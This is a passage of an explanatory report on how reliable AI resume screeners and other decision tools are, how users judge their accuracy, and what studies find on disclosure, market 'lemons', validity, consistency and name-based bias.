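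| Outputs checked | Right | 95% range for the tool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 64% to 95% |
| 100 | 85 | 77% to 91% |
| 500 | 425 | 82% to 88% |

The recruiter from the earlier example could not reliably tell from 20 checks whether she has the good screener, which is right 80% of the time, or the bad one, which is right 60% of the time. Suppose she keeps her screener if it gets at least 14 of 20 resumes right. The bad screener would pass this test about 25% of the time, and the good one would fail it about 9% of the time.

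Rare mistakes are even harder to detect. A tool that gets one case in ten wrong will still get 20 in a row right about 12% of the time, so a short trial without mistakes is weak evidence that the tool is reliable. If the mistakes fall mainly on a small group, such as applicants returning from a career break, a trial of 20 resumes may not include anyone from that group.

These figures also assume that the user checks cases at random. People probably check the outputs that look odd instead, so they will miss the mistakes that look plausible, which are the ones they most need to know about.

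### When tested accuracy does not carry over

Users who can't test a tool themselves can look for accuracy figures from someone else. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy labels help people avoid bad tools (*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*). But a figure measured on one set of cases may be badly wrong for another.

Workado, an American company, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado had taken the 98.3% from the students' results on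 academic text and had not tested the tool on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted. On a mix of human and AI text that was not academic, the students' best result was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado settled the case, so these remain the FTC's allegations.

An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is roughly true for AI-written text, but a coin toss would also label half of human-written texts as AI. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% accuracy on AI-written text come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model classified about 96% of the human texts correctly.

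On those assumptions, the tool's overall accuracy depends on how many of the texts it checks are AI-written. It would be right about 92% of the time if 10% of them were, but only about 57% of the time if 90% were. Workado promoted the tool to marketers who wanted to know whether their own AI-written copy would read as human, so the lower figure is much closer to the accuracy they would get. A seller could quote either figure honestly and still mislead a buyer with a different mix of texts.

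The dot-guessing experiment isolates the same effect. For another group, Biermann and colleagues alternated the clustered images with images whose dots were evenly spread. The algorithm worked the same way throughout, but its estimates were accurate for the even images and much too low for the clustered ones. Participants followed it more closely when it was accurate, so people can learn where a tool works. But these participants had three advantages that a recruiter usually lacks: an explanation of the method, a visible difference between the two kinds of image, and the right answer after every round.

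Averages across many customers can also hide how a tool performs for one of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines recommendations from pymetrics, a vendor whose assessments influence hiring at many employers, and argues that analysts should look at each position separately. It gives the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Such a tool could recommend equal numbers of men and women overall while excluding one sex from each job. The argument is about discrimination, but it also applies to accuracy. A screener that is right 85% of the time across all of a vendor's customers may do much worse on one employer's vacancies.

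### Judging a tool by what people find hard

Without good figures on a tool's reliability, users extrapolate from the outputs they have seen. This can mislead them because an AI tool that does a hard task well may fail at an easier one, whereas people can reasonably assume that a colleague who does advanced statistics can also add up a column of numbers.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people extrapolate the "human generalization function". They distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark from the accuracy a user experiences. Let t(x) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Benchmark accuracy is Σ p(x)·t(x), where p(x) is each question's fixed share of the test. The accuracy a user experiences is Σ h(x)·t(x), where h(x) is each question's share of the questions the user asks,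 which depends on what the user believes the model can do.

A more capable model can give worse results if users misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and always get right answers. If she assumes that the second model can do all three subjects and uses it equally for each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

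To find out how people extrapolate, the researchers asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly paired questions, people did not change their estimates, but when they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could partly predict.

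Vafa and colleagues then used that small model to estimate what people would expect of eight larger ones. When mistakes and missed opportunities counted equally, GPT-4 matched those expectations best. When mistakes were so much worse than missed opportunities that people should use a model only if they were 99% sure it would be right, GPT-4 came last. But the scores were close, at 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the top model on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 still came first when the required confidence was 90%. The comparison also relied on estimated expectations, and all eight larger models are now old.

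Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave 414 school maths problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Other participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on those problems, though this expectation was about half as strong as it was for people. Seeing ChatGPT fail a problem that is easy for people also lowered their opinion of it more than seeing it fail a hard one.

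In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on this policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" instead, 73% settled on the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

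The same habit can lead people to reject a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some mistakes by a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly useful. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install one or recommend baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Among parents who saw mistakes of the first kind, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the second kind. The first group was also more likely to use the chatbot afterwards, but only about 15 people in that group and 6 in the other did so.

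Other work suggests that people think AI is more human, or more uniform in its abilities, than it is. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's own. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. A recruiter who has watched a screener extract degrees and dates perfectly may therefore assume it is just as good at judging whether someone can do the job.

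In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 23 cents among people who saw it fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents among those who saw it fail on complex ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had expected a larger one. They suggest that people may not mind odd failures if the pattern is easy to see. The pattern was unusually easy to see in this experiment because the tasks appeared roughly in order of difficulty.

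The bids also fell only from 27 cents after one failure in ten tries to 21 cents after five. Someone who took the tool's record at face value would have valued a try at 45 cents in the first case and 25 cents in the second. Participants had reasons to bid cautiously, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves, but they seem to have treated a good tool and a mediocre one as much more alike than they were.

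### Products made from several suppliers' parts

A resume screener often has no single maker who could answer a customer's questions about it. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe hiring systems that combine one company's resume parser with another's ranking model on a third company's platform, with cut-offs that the employer sets. The employer usually gets a summary and can't inspect the components. Each vendor knows its own component but sees little of how it performs on a particular employer's applicants. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated.

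A tool can be unreliable even if each of its parts does well when tested separately, because errors accumulate and parts interact. If a resume screener needs all three of its components to be right, and each handles 95% of resumes correctly with independent errors, the screener gets only about 86% right. A parser's mistake may also be harmless until the screener uses a ranking model that gives weight to the field the parser got wrong.

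Li and colleagues note that job platforms such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter use machine learning to decide which applicants to recommend, so an employer that posts a vacancy there may already be relying on a screener it never chose. In the Workado case, the students had posted their test results online, but the advertisements that the FTC quotes did not mention the students' model, so a customer who read them would not have known where to find the results.

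Earlier checks of a tool also become less informative whenever the supplier changes one of its parts. Sharma and Molamohammadi write that suppliers continuously update parsers, retrain models and adjust thresholds, though their paper is a review of research and regulation and doesn't measure how much such changes affect accuracy. Suppose a recruiter carefully checks 20 outputs a month and the supplier updates the screener every three months. She will never have more than 60 checks on the current version, and if 51 of those outputs are right, its accuracy could still be anywhere from 74% to 92%.

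## What do people do when good and bad tools look alike?

Buyers who cannot tell a reliable tool from an unreliable one will pay the same price for either. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed that this can drive good products off the market. His main example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out to be bad. Erlei and colleagues built a small experimental market for AI tools to see how users behave when some of the tools are lemons.

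### How lemons drive out good products

Suppose a good resume screener is worth $10,000 a year to an employer and a bad one, a "lemon", is worth $2,000. A good screener costs its maker $7,000 a year to supply, and a lemon costs $1,000. Employers can't tell the two apart, but they know what share of the screeners on sale are lemons, so they will pay at most the average value.

If 30% of screeners are lemons, that average is $7,600, and the makers of good screeners still earn a profit. If 40% are lemons, it is $6,800, and the makers of good screeners lose $200 on every sale, so some of them leave the market. This raises the share of lemons and lowers the price employers will pay, which drives out more makers of good screeners. In the end only lemons are left, selling for $2,000 or less. An employer would have paid $8,000 for a good screener, and its maker would have sold at that price, but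 the employer can't tell which sellers have one.

The makers of good screeners could try to prove their quality. If buyers can check claims at no cost, the best makers will publish their results, the next best will follow so that buyers don't assume they are worse, and soon only the makers of bad screeners will stay silent. Economists call this "unraveling". Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that it often stops partway, because sellers publish their good figures and hide or delay the bad ones.

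Compulsory disclosure has worked fairly well in some other markets. Prominently displayed hygiene grades led restaurants to improve and diners to choose cleaner ones. Public report cards for health care providers also changed patients' choices, but led some providers to become selective about which patients they took. AI tools are harder to grade than restaurants because a tool's test score may not apply to the buyer's cases.

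### A market with ten tools

Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people online to make 30 yes-or-no decisions each. Ten were about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI tools. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, for each correct answer, and learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

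Good tools were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, only 15%. Each pool of ten tools contained three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group. The researchers didn't tell participants the number, only that it stayed the same. They replaced all ten tools after every decision, so nobody could find a good tool and stick with it.

Participants saw one of three amounts of information about the tools:

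- **No disclosure:** only the tools' names.
- **Partial disclosure:** an accuracy score of roughly 65% or 90%. Every good tool had the high score, but so did a third of the lemons.
- **Full disclosure:** the accuracy score and a rating of the tool's training data, which together identified every lemon. Only one group of 30 people, with nine lemons in the pool, had this information.

The lemons with high scores represent tools that do well on a benchmark and badly in use. A low score always meant a lemon, but a high score only made a good tool more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let λ be the share of lemons, γ the share of good tools with a high score, and β the share of lemons with a high score. Then

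P(good | high score) = (1 − λ)γ / [(1 − λ)γ + λβ]

With six lemons in the pool, λ is 0.6, γ is 1 and β is 1/3. The top of the fraction is 0.4 and the bottom is 0.4 + 0.2, so a high score raises the chance that a tool is good from 40% to 67%. Counting gives the same result, since six tools in the pool have high scores and four of them are good.

That increase is enough to make using a tool better than deciding alone. Following a good tool earns 27 coins per decision on average (90% of 30), and following a lemon earns 4.5. Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people deciding alone would be right about 55% of the time, which earns 16.5 coins. Following a tool picked at random from the six-lemon pool earns 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, 3 fewer than deciding alone. Following one picked from those with high scores earns 19.5 coins, 3 more than deciding alone.

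| Lemons in pool | Chance of a good tool, random pick | Expected gain over deciding alone | Chance of a good tool, high score | Expected gain over deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | +3.75 coins | 87.5% | +7.7 coins |
| 6 | 40% | −3 coins | 67% | +3 coins |
| 9 | 10% | −9.75 coins | 25% | −6.4 coins |

These gains follow from the accuracy rates and payments stated in the paper. They match the paper's payoff table for six lemons but differ from it by up to 1.5 coins for three and nine lemons, though the differences don't change which choice is best.

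### How often participants used the tools

Participants used the tools less when more of them were lemons, but they adjusted too little. In the groups with no disclosure or partial disclosure, they delegated 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. Someone who was right 55% of the time without the tools would have done best to delegate every decision when there were three lemons and none when there were nine.

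Participants also learned little about how many of the ten tools were lemons. The researchers asked them several times to estimate the number. They guessed too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and their guesses barely improved. Yet the evidence was fairly clear, since someone who delegated ten decisions to randomly chosen tools could expect about seven right answers with three lemons and about two with nine.

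Behaviour changed somewhat more than beliefs did. In the groups without disclosure, the fitted trend implies that a person who began by delegating half of her decisions would end up delegating about 67% with three lemons and about 39% with nine. Erlei and colleagues describe these effects as small and note that most of the learning in the three-lemon group happened early.

Akerlof assumed that buyers know the average quality of what is on sale, but these participants didn't. They were too cautious when lemons were rare, so in a real market good sellers would lose customers. When lemons were common, they weren't cautious enough, so sellers of lemons would keep much of their business and their customers would bear the losses.

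### What the accuracy scores changed

Showing accuracy scores did not significantly change how often people delegated, whatever the number of lemons. This is most surprising with six lemons, where the scores turned delegation from a losing choice into a winning one for the average person. But the scores did help people choose better tools. The share of delegated decisions that went to lemons was significantly lower with scores in all three pools. Without scores, it was close to the share of lemons in the pool, as if people had chosen at random.

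The better choices raised earnings when lemons were not too common. The table shows the gain for each set of ten decisions and the chance that a randomly chosen high-scoring tool is a lemon.

| Lemons in pool | Gain from showing accuracy scores | Lemons among tools with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.4 coins | 1 in 8 (12.5%) |
| 6 | 23.8 coins | 2 in 6 (33%) |
| 9 | 8.0 coins (not significant) | 3 in 4 (75%) |

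Each correct answer earned 30 coins, so the first two gains amount to about 1.2 and 0.8 more correct answers out of ten. The paper claims that accuracy scores made up for a doubling of the number of lemons, but in its own regression they made up for just under two-thirds of the lost earnings. Without scores, people with six lemons earned 39 coins less per ten decisions than people with three lemons and no scores. With scores, they earned 14 coins less than that same group.

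Erlei and colleagues also argue that people used the scores less well as lemons became more common. They report that participants picked lemons about as rarely as possible when the pool had three, but 15 percentage points too often when it had six and 55 points too often when it had nine. The 55-point figure can't be a comparison with the best possible result, because even someone who used the scores perfectly would have picked lemons 75% of the time in the nine-lemon pool, and participants could have exceeded that by at most 25 points.

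The researchers seem to have used a different benchmark, the share of the whole pool made up of high-scoring lemons, which is 20% with six lemons and 30% with nine. If so, participants picked lemons about 35% and 85% of the time, only about 2 and 10 points more often than if they had chosen at random among the high-scoring tools. Most of the apparent decline in people's skill comes from high scores being less informative. The bigger mistake in the nine-lemon pool was to delegate at all, since even a high-scoring tool was right only about 34% of the time.

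With full disclosure, people could always identify a tool that was right 90% of the time, and they earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than the nine-lemon group without disclosure. But they still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than they would have by delegating everything, which amounts to about five correct answers out of 30. This implies that they were right only about half the time when they decided for themselves.

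### How far the results apply to real tools

The lemons in this experiment were unusually bad. On a yes-or-no question, a tool that is right 15% of the time is much worse than a coin toss, and anyone who recognised one could do the opposite of what it recommended. A poor resume screener would more likely be one that is right 60% of the time, like the bad one in the earlier example with 100 resumes.

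If the lemons had been right 60% of the time, a random tool from the six-lemon pool would have been right 72% of the time, and a high-scoring one 80% of the time. Delegating would have helped the average participant with or without the scores, so the scores would have mattered less. But learning from experience would have been harder. Ten delegated decisions would have produced about eight right answers with three lemons in the pool, instead of seven, and about six with nine lemons, instead of two. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from a typical bad tool and makes bad tools easier to notice than they usually are.

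Replacing the pool after every decision also made the market less realistic. An employer normally keeps a screener for months or years and can build up a record of its performance, even if selective feedback and software updates make that record hard to interpret. Participants could learn only how good the tools were on average, like someone trying one unfamiliar writing aid after another.

Prices were fixed, and the simulated sellers could not enter, leave or change what they disclosed. The experiment therefore tests how buyers react to lemons but not whether lemons drive good sellers out. It also leaves out sellers trying to earn a high score without building a better tool. Participants knew that exactly a third of lemons had high scores. If that share rose above about 58% in the six-lemon pool, the average person would no longer do better by choosing a high-scoring tool than by deciding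 alone. If every lemon had a high score, buyers could not use the scores to tell good tools from lemons.

The stakes were also small, at about ten pence per answer, so some participants may have preferred to try the puzzles themselves. An employer choosing a screener has more reason to study the evidence. Participants also handed over a decision before seeing the tool's answer, which is closer to adopting a tool than to relying on one. Two other groups of researchers have tested whether accuracy figures help people who have a single tool, see its output and can still reject it.

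### Telling people how accurate one tool is

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s. On the show, three contestants each claimed to be the same person, and only the real one had to answer questions truthfully. In the main experiment, 545 people read five transcripts and guessed who was real in each, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. They then saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group, and about half the participants learned how many it got right before deciding whether to switch.

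| AI's accuracy | Participants told? | Switched to the AI's guess | First guesses right | Final guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 30% | 25% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | 40% | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 42% | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | 37% | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 36% | 46% |

People who didn't know how accurate the AI was switched about equally often whether the AI was good or bad. On average, they expected it to get about three of the five transcripts right, or 60%. Telling people it was right 20% or 40% of the time made them switch less, while telling them it was right 60% of the time made no significant difference. The accuracy figure seems to have mattered only when it corrected people's expectations.

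Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protected people from the worst AI adviser, but their results don't show this. Accuracy fell from 30% to 25% among people who didn't know how bad the adviser was and stayed at 25% among those who did. The groups differed only in their first guesses, which they made before they heard about the AI, so disclosure can't have caused the difference. There is better evidence that disclosure helped with the adviser that was 40% accurate. People who knew its accuracy got 44% of their final guesses right, compared with 38% for those who didn't, though about two points of that gap were already there in the first guesses.

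Good and bad advisers are harder to compare because each level of accuracy came with its own five transcripts. People's first guesses were worst on the transcripts where the adviser was right only 20% of the time, so some of the difference in final accuracy comes from harder transcripts rather than worse advice.

People also relied too little on the best adviser. They would have got 60% of answers right by following it every time, but fewer than 50% of their final answers were right, whether or not they knew how good it was. One likely reason is that they overrated themselves and so saw the AI as no better than they were. In the group that was not told the adviser's accuracy, people estimated, on average, about a 60% chance that their first guesses were right, but only 37% were.

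### Explaining what the figure means

Some people may ignore an accuracy figure because they don't have a feel for percentages. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 people who decided on ten loan applications. Participants made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw that the system was 75% accurate, and a third saw that figure compared with a five-day weather forecast, a Covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains, depending on the participant.

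Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how often people followed the AI. Final accuracy was 54% with the recommendation alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with a comparison. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so people in all three groups would have done much better by following it every time. People who were less comfortable with numbers did not benefit more from the comparisons than others did.

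The lower accuracy in the comparison group was statistically significant, but its cause is unclear. He and colleagues suggest that the comparisons made people warier by reminding them that the AI could be wrong. If that were the main reason, this group should have followed the AI noticeably less often, but the study found no significant difference in how often they did.

Participants' comments show how a comparison can fail to help. Several had no idea how punctual French trains were, and one distrusted weather forecasts and so distrusted the AI too. Others said the percentage was clear enough on its own. People who knew the subject of the comparison found it more useful and felt they understood the system better, but this didn't improve their decisions.

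The researchers then ran a second study with 248 people, each of whom saw all three kinds of comparison. This reduced the risk that the result depended on one person's opinion of trains or vaccines. The comparisons still did not lead people to rely on the AI appropriately.

The first study tested only one accuracy figure, 75%, which may have been close to what people expected anyway. An earlier experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues, which He and colleagues describe, fits this explanation. People predicted whether someone would want to see their date again. They agreed with the AI in about 75% of their final decisions when they had no accuracy figure, and a figure of 60% or 70% made no difference. A figure of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%. The stated figure no longer had an effect once people saw how accurate the AI had been on their own cases.

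Accuracy figures therefore appear more useful for choosing between tools than for deciding how much to rely on one. In the market experiment, people could compare ten scores and avoid the low ones without working out what a score meant for their own decisions. A recruiter with a single screener can compare its score only with her own accuracy, which she may badly overestimate. An employer choosing among several screeners can make better use of the figures, provided each vendor measured accuracy the same way and on similar applicants.

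He and colleagues think overconfidence is the most likely reason their participants followed the AI too little. They did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, but in a pilot study, 20 people working without advice got only 43% of the loan decisions right. The confidence ratings in the lie-detection experiment also support this explanation.

Overconfidence is less convincing as the full explanation for the market experiment, where people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Those with full disclosure still made 42% of the decisions themselves, despite doing little better than a coin toss on them. Either they stayed overconfident despite repeated feedback, or they had another reason to decide for themselves. Erlei and colleagues suggest a wish to stay in control or a lingering distrust of AI, but they measured neither.

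## How reliable are resume screeners?

A reliable resume screener would give higher scores to people who go on to do the job better, give the same answer whenever it gets the same resume, and ignore both traits unrelated to the job and text that applicants plant in their resumes to influence it. An accuracy figure could describe any of these properties. Researchers can test each one separately, and a screener that passes one test may fail another.

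The main limit of this evidence is that most audits test general language models prompted to act as recruiters, because few vendors let outsiders test their commercial screeners. A vendor may add its own parser, prompts and cut-offs, which could make the product better or worse than the model inside it. The audits apply most directly to employers who use a general model without modifying it. Castleman, Shen and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies do this, but note that business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to get (*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026).

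### Predicting who will do the job well

Predictive validity is how well a screening score predicts later job performance. Few studies measure it, partly because employers never see rejected applicants at work. The closest evidence on resumes is Cowgill's 2020 study of a machine-learning screener. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports that the screener chose better candidates than human reviewers did, and *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) adds that the people it selected were generally more productive. In a 2018 study of job tests rather than resume screeners, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who overruled a test's recommendations hired people who stayed for less time. The Cowgill and Hoffman studies both came out before employers could simply prompt a language model to grade resumes.

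Awuah and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a related task, grading essays in job applications. A Ghanaian charity that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools asks applicants for six short essays, grades each from 1 to 5, and invites everyone with a total of at least 18 to a day of in-person assessment. For each of 697 applicants, the researchers randomly chose whether the grades that counted came from a person, a person who had seen GPT-4's grades, or GPT-4 alone. The in-person assessors did not know which had been used. GPT-4 alone raised the share of applicants who ended up with a job by about 11 percentage points, or 73%, compared with people alone. There was no such gain when people saw GPT-4's grades and could overrule them.

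Those figures imply a rise from about 15% of applicants to 26%. Because the pass mark was fixed, a more lenient grader would also have sent more people to the assessment day, and some of them would have got jobs. Part of the gain could come from leniency rather than better judgement. The study also measured who got the job, so it doesn't show whether the people hired taught well.

Castleman and colleagues avoided the problem of missing outcomes by building pairs of resumes in which one applicant was clearly better. They took 186 real job adverts and used language models to write a resume that met each advert's requirements. They made weaker versions by removing required qualifications and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better resume in 96% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the nine models scored below 95%, and they did worse when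 the two resumes were more alike. Larger and newer models generally did better.

The researchers also tested pairs of equally qualified candidates, where a sound screener should decline to choose. The models often chose one anyway. A recruiter who sees only the final ranking can't tell these arbitrary choices from well-founded ones.

This test shows whether a model can match a resume to a job advert. It doesn't show whether the advert lists what makes someone good at the job, and it assumes that every resume is true. Aka and colleagues examined that assumption with software that interviews applicants about their skills. An independent developer checked 180 of the software's skill ratings and agreed with 96%. Of the applicants who completed an interview for a junior programming job, 21% had listed at least one required skill in which the software found no ability. A screener would miss these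 false claims even if it read every resume perfectly.

Aka and colleagues also tested how well the usual application data predict who will pass a final interview with a person, using records of 4,372 candidates. Given one candidate who passed and one who failed, their model ranked the one who passed higher 78% of the time for most jobs but only 62% for junior jobs. Guessing would give 50%. Adding the results of the AI interview raised these figures to 86% and 79%.

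### Field experiments on AI interviews

The two largest experiments with results favourable to AI in hiring studied interviews rather than resume screeners, and people still made the hiring decisions in both. They show that AI can gather useful information about applicants, but not that a screener can safely reject people by itself.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the larger experiment, conducted with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. A recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test before deciding whether to offer them a job. Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received job offers, compared with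 8.70% of those interviewed by people. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

Most of the rise in retention came from the larger number of offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month, though a month is a short time to judge a hire. Recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher than their own, which might mean only that they were more generous. But generosity alone would probably have let in weaker employees, and retention among people who accepted offers rose slightly. The AI's interviews also covered more of the required topics on average. After the experiment ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the study's partner, the recruitment subsidiary of the firm's parent group.

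Aka and colleagues ran the other experiment on a recruitment platform, where 34,493 people applied for one junior programming job. The researchers randomly assigned some applicants to ordinary screening and invited the rest to an AI interview first. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group for a final interview with a hiring manager, who didn't know which group each finalist came from. The pass rate was 54% for finalists from the AI group and 34% for the others, counting the six who did not attend as failures.

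This result rests on about 19 passes against 12, despite the huge number of applicants. If the AI interview had made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. Adjusting for differences between the finalists gives a gap of 26 points and stronger statistical evidence. Also, 75% of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it, so those who did may have been keener to get the job.

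A second experiment by the same team removed that complication by having all 1,108 candidates complete the AI interview but showing the results to only some recruiters. Among finalists chosen by recruiters who saw the results, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen from resumes and resume scores alone. This is better evidence that the interview itself provided useful information. Neither experiment tracked how people performed in the job, and two of the study's authors are affiliated with micro1, which makes the interview software.

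*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of a widely used commercial AI tool. The tool and professional recruiters separately scored recorded interviews with applicants for three technology jobs. The tool's scores predicted employment and seniority 12 months later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores or measures taken from CVs. These outcomes don't directly measure job performance, but they are more informative than whether an applicant passed the next interview.

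### Giving the same answer to the same resume

A screener can be good at recognising strong applicants overall and still be inconsistent. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested language models on several versions of each applicant's resume, which differed in wording, structure and polish but not in evidence of competence. The models had to choose between applicants. Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the models at recognising the stronger applicant, reversed 29.6% of its choices when the presentation changed, and Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. Choosing at random would reverse about half. These are small models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

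*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 resumes for 14 roles in India. The researchers started with one resume per role that met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. When people checked these changes, about 80% of their judgements matched the researchers' view of which version was stronger.

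The order of the resumes affected the models' choices. When comparing two resumes, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both picked the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker resume was more likely to win in those cases, but this doesn't follow, because the models could also declare a tie. When choosing from four resumes, the models were most likely to pick the strongest if it came last.

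Other models favour the top of the list. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models to rank four applicants and found that the applicant listed first gained about a tenth of a place. Because the effect of order differs between models, an employer can't correct for it without testing its own screener. It can instead run each comparison in several orders and combine the results, though this takes more computing.

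The results also depended on the form of the answer. Roy and colleagues asked the models for either a shortlist-or-reject decision on each resume or a score from 0 to 100, and repeated every request 20 times. The table shows in how many of the 14 roles the shortlisting rate or average score fell after they removed required qualifications.

| Model | One removed: shortlist or reject | One removed: score | Three removed: shortlist or reject | Three removed: score |
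|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

Scores reflect missing qualifications much better than shortlisting decisions do, although the table exaggerates the difference. An average score nearly always changes a little, while a shortlisting rate can stay the same. By chance alone, the average score would fall in about seven roles, but chance can't explain falls in 13 or 14. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed from the resume, but still shortlisted it every time.

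The same score can also mean different things when it comes from different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions, and found it was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. A resume that scored 60 would pass with the first two models and fail with the others. An employer that changes the model in its screener but keeps the old cut-off could start rejecting many more people without meaning to.

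Human recruiters are not a very steady benchmark. In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) asked 277 recruiters in Ecuador to choose between two applicants for each of ten jobs and gave GPT-4o-mini the same task. The recruiters' choices were distributed as if about 89% were random and 11% followed GPT-4o-mini's usual behaviour. The applicants in each pair had roughly equal qualifications, so this doesn't mean the recruiters were usually wrong.

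### Ignoring names

Most research on irrelevant traits uses a name-swap audit. Researchers make two copies of a resume and give each a name associated with a different group, such as Black and White Americans. Nothing else differs, so if one group's names do better across many pairs, the names must be the cause. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious resumes to employers in Boston and Chicago, and resumes with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

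*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to 14 language models, asking each model whether to call back the applicants in 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, recommended calling back only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. That is a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or about 2.1 percentage points, in favour of White-sounding names.

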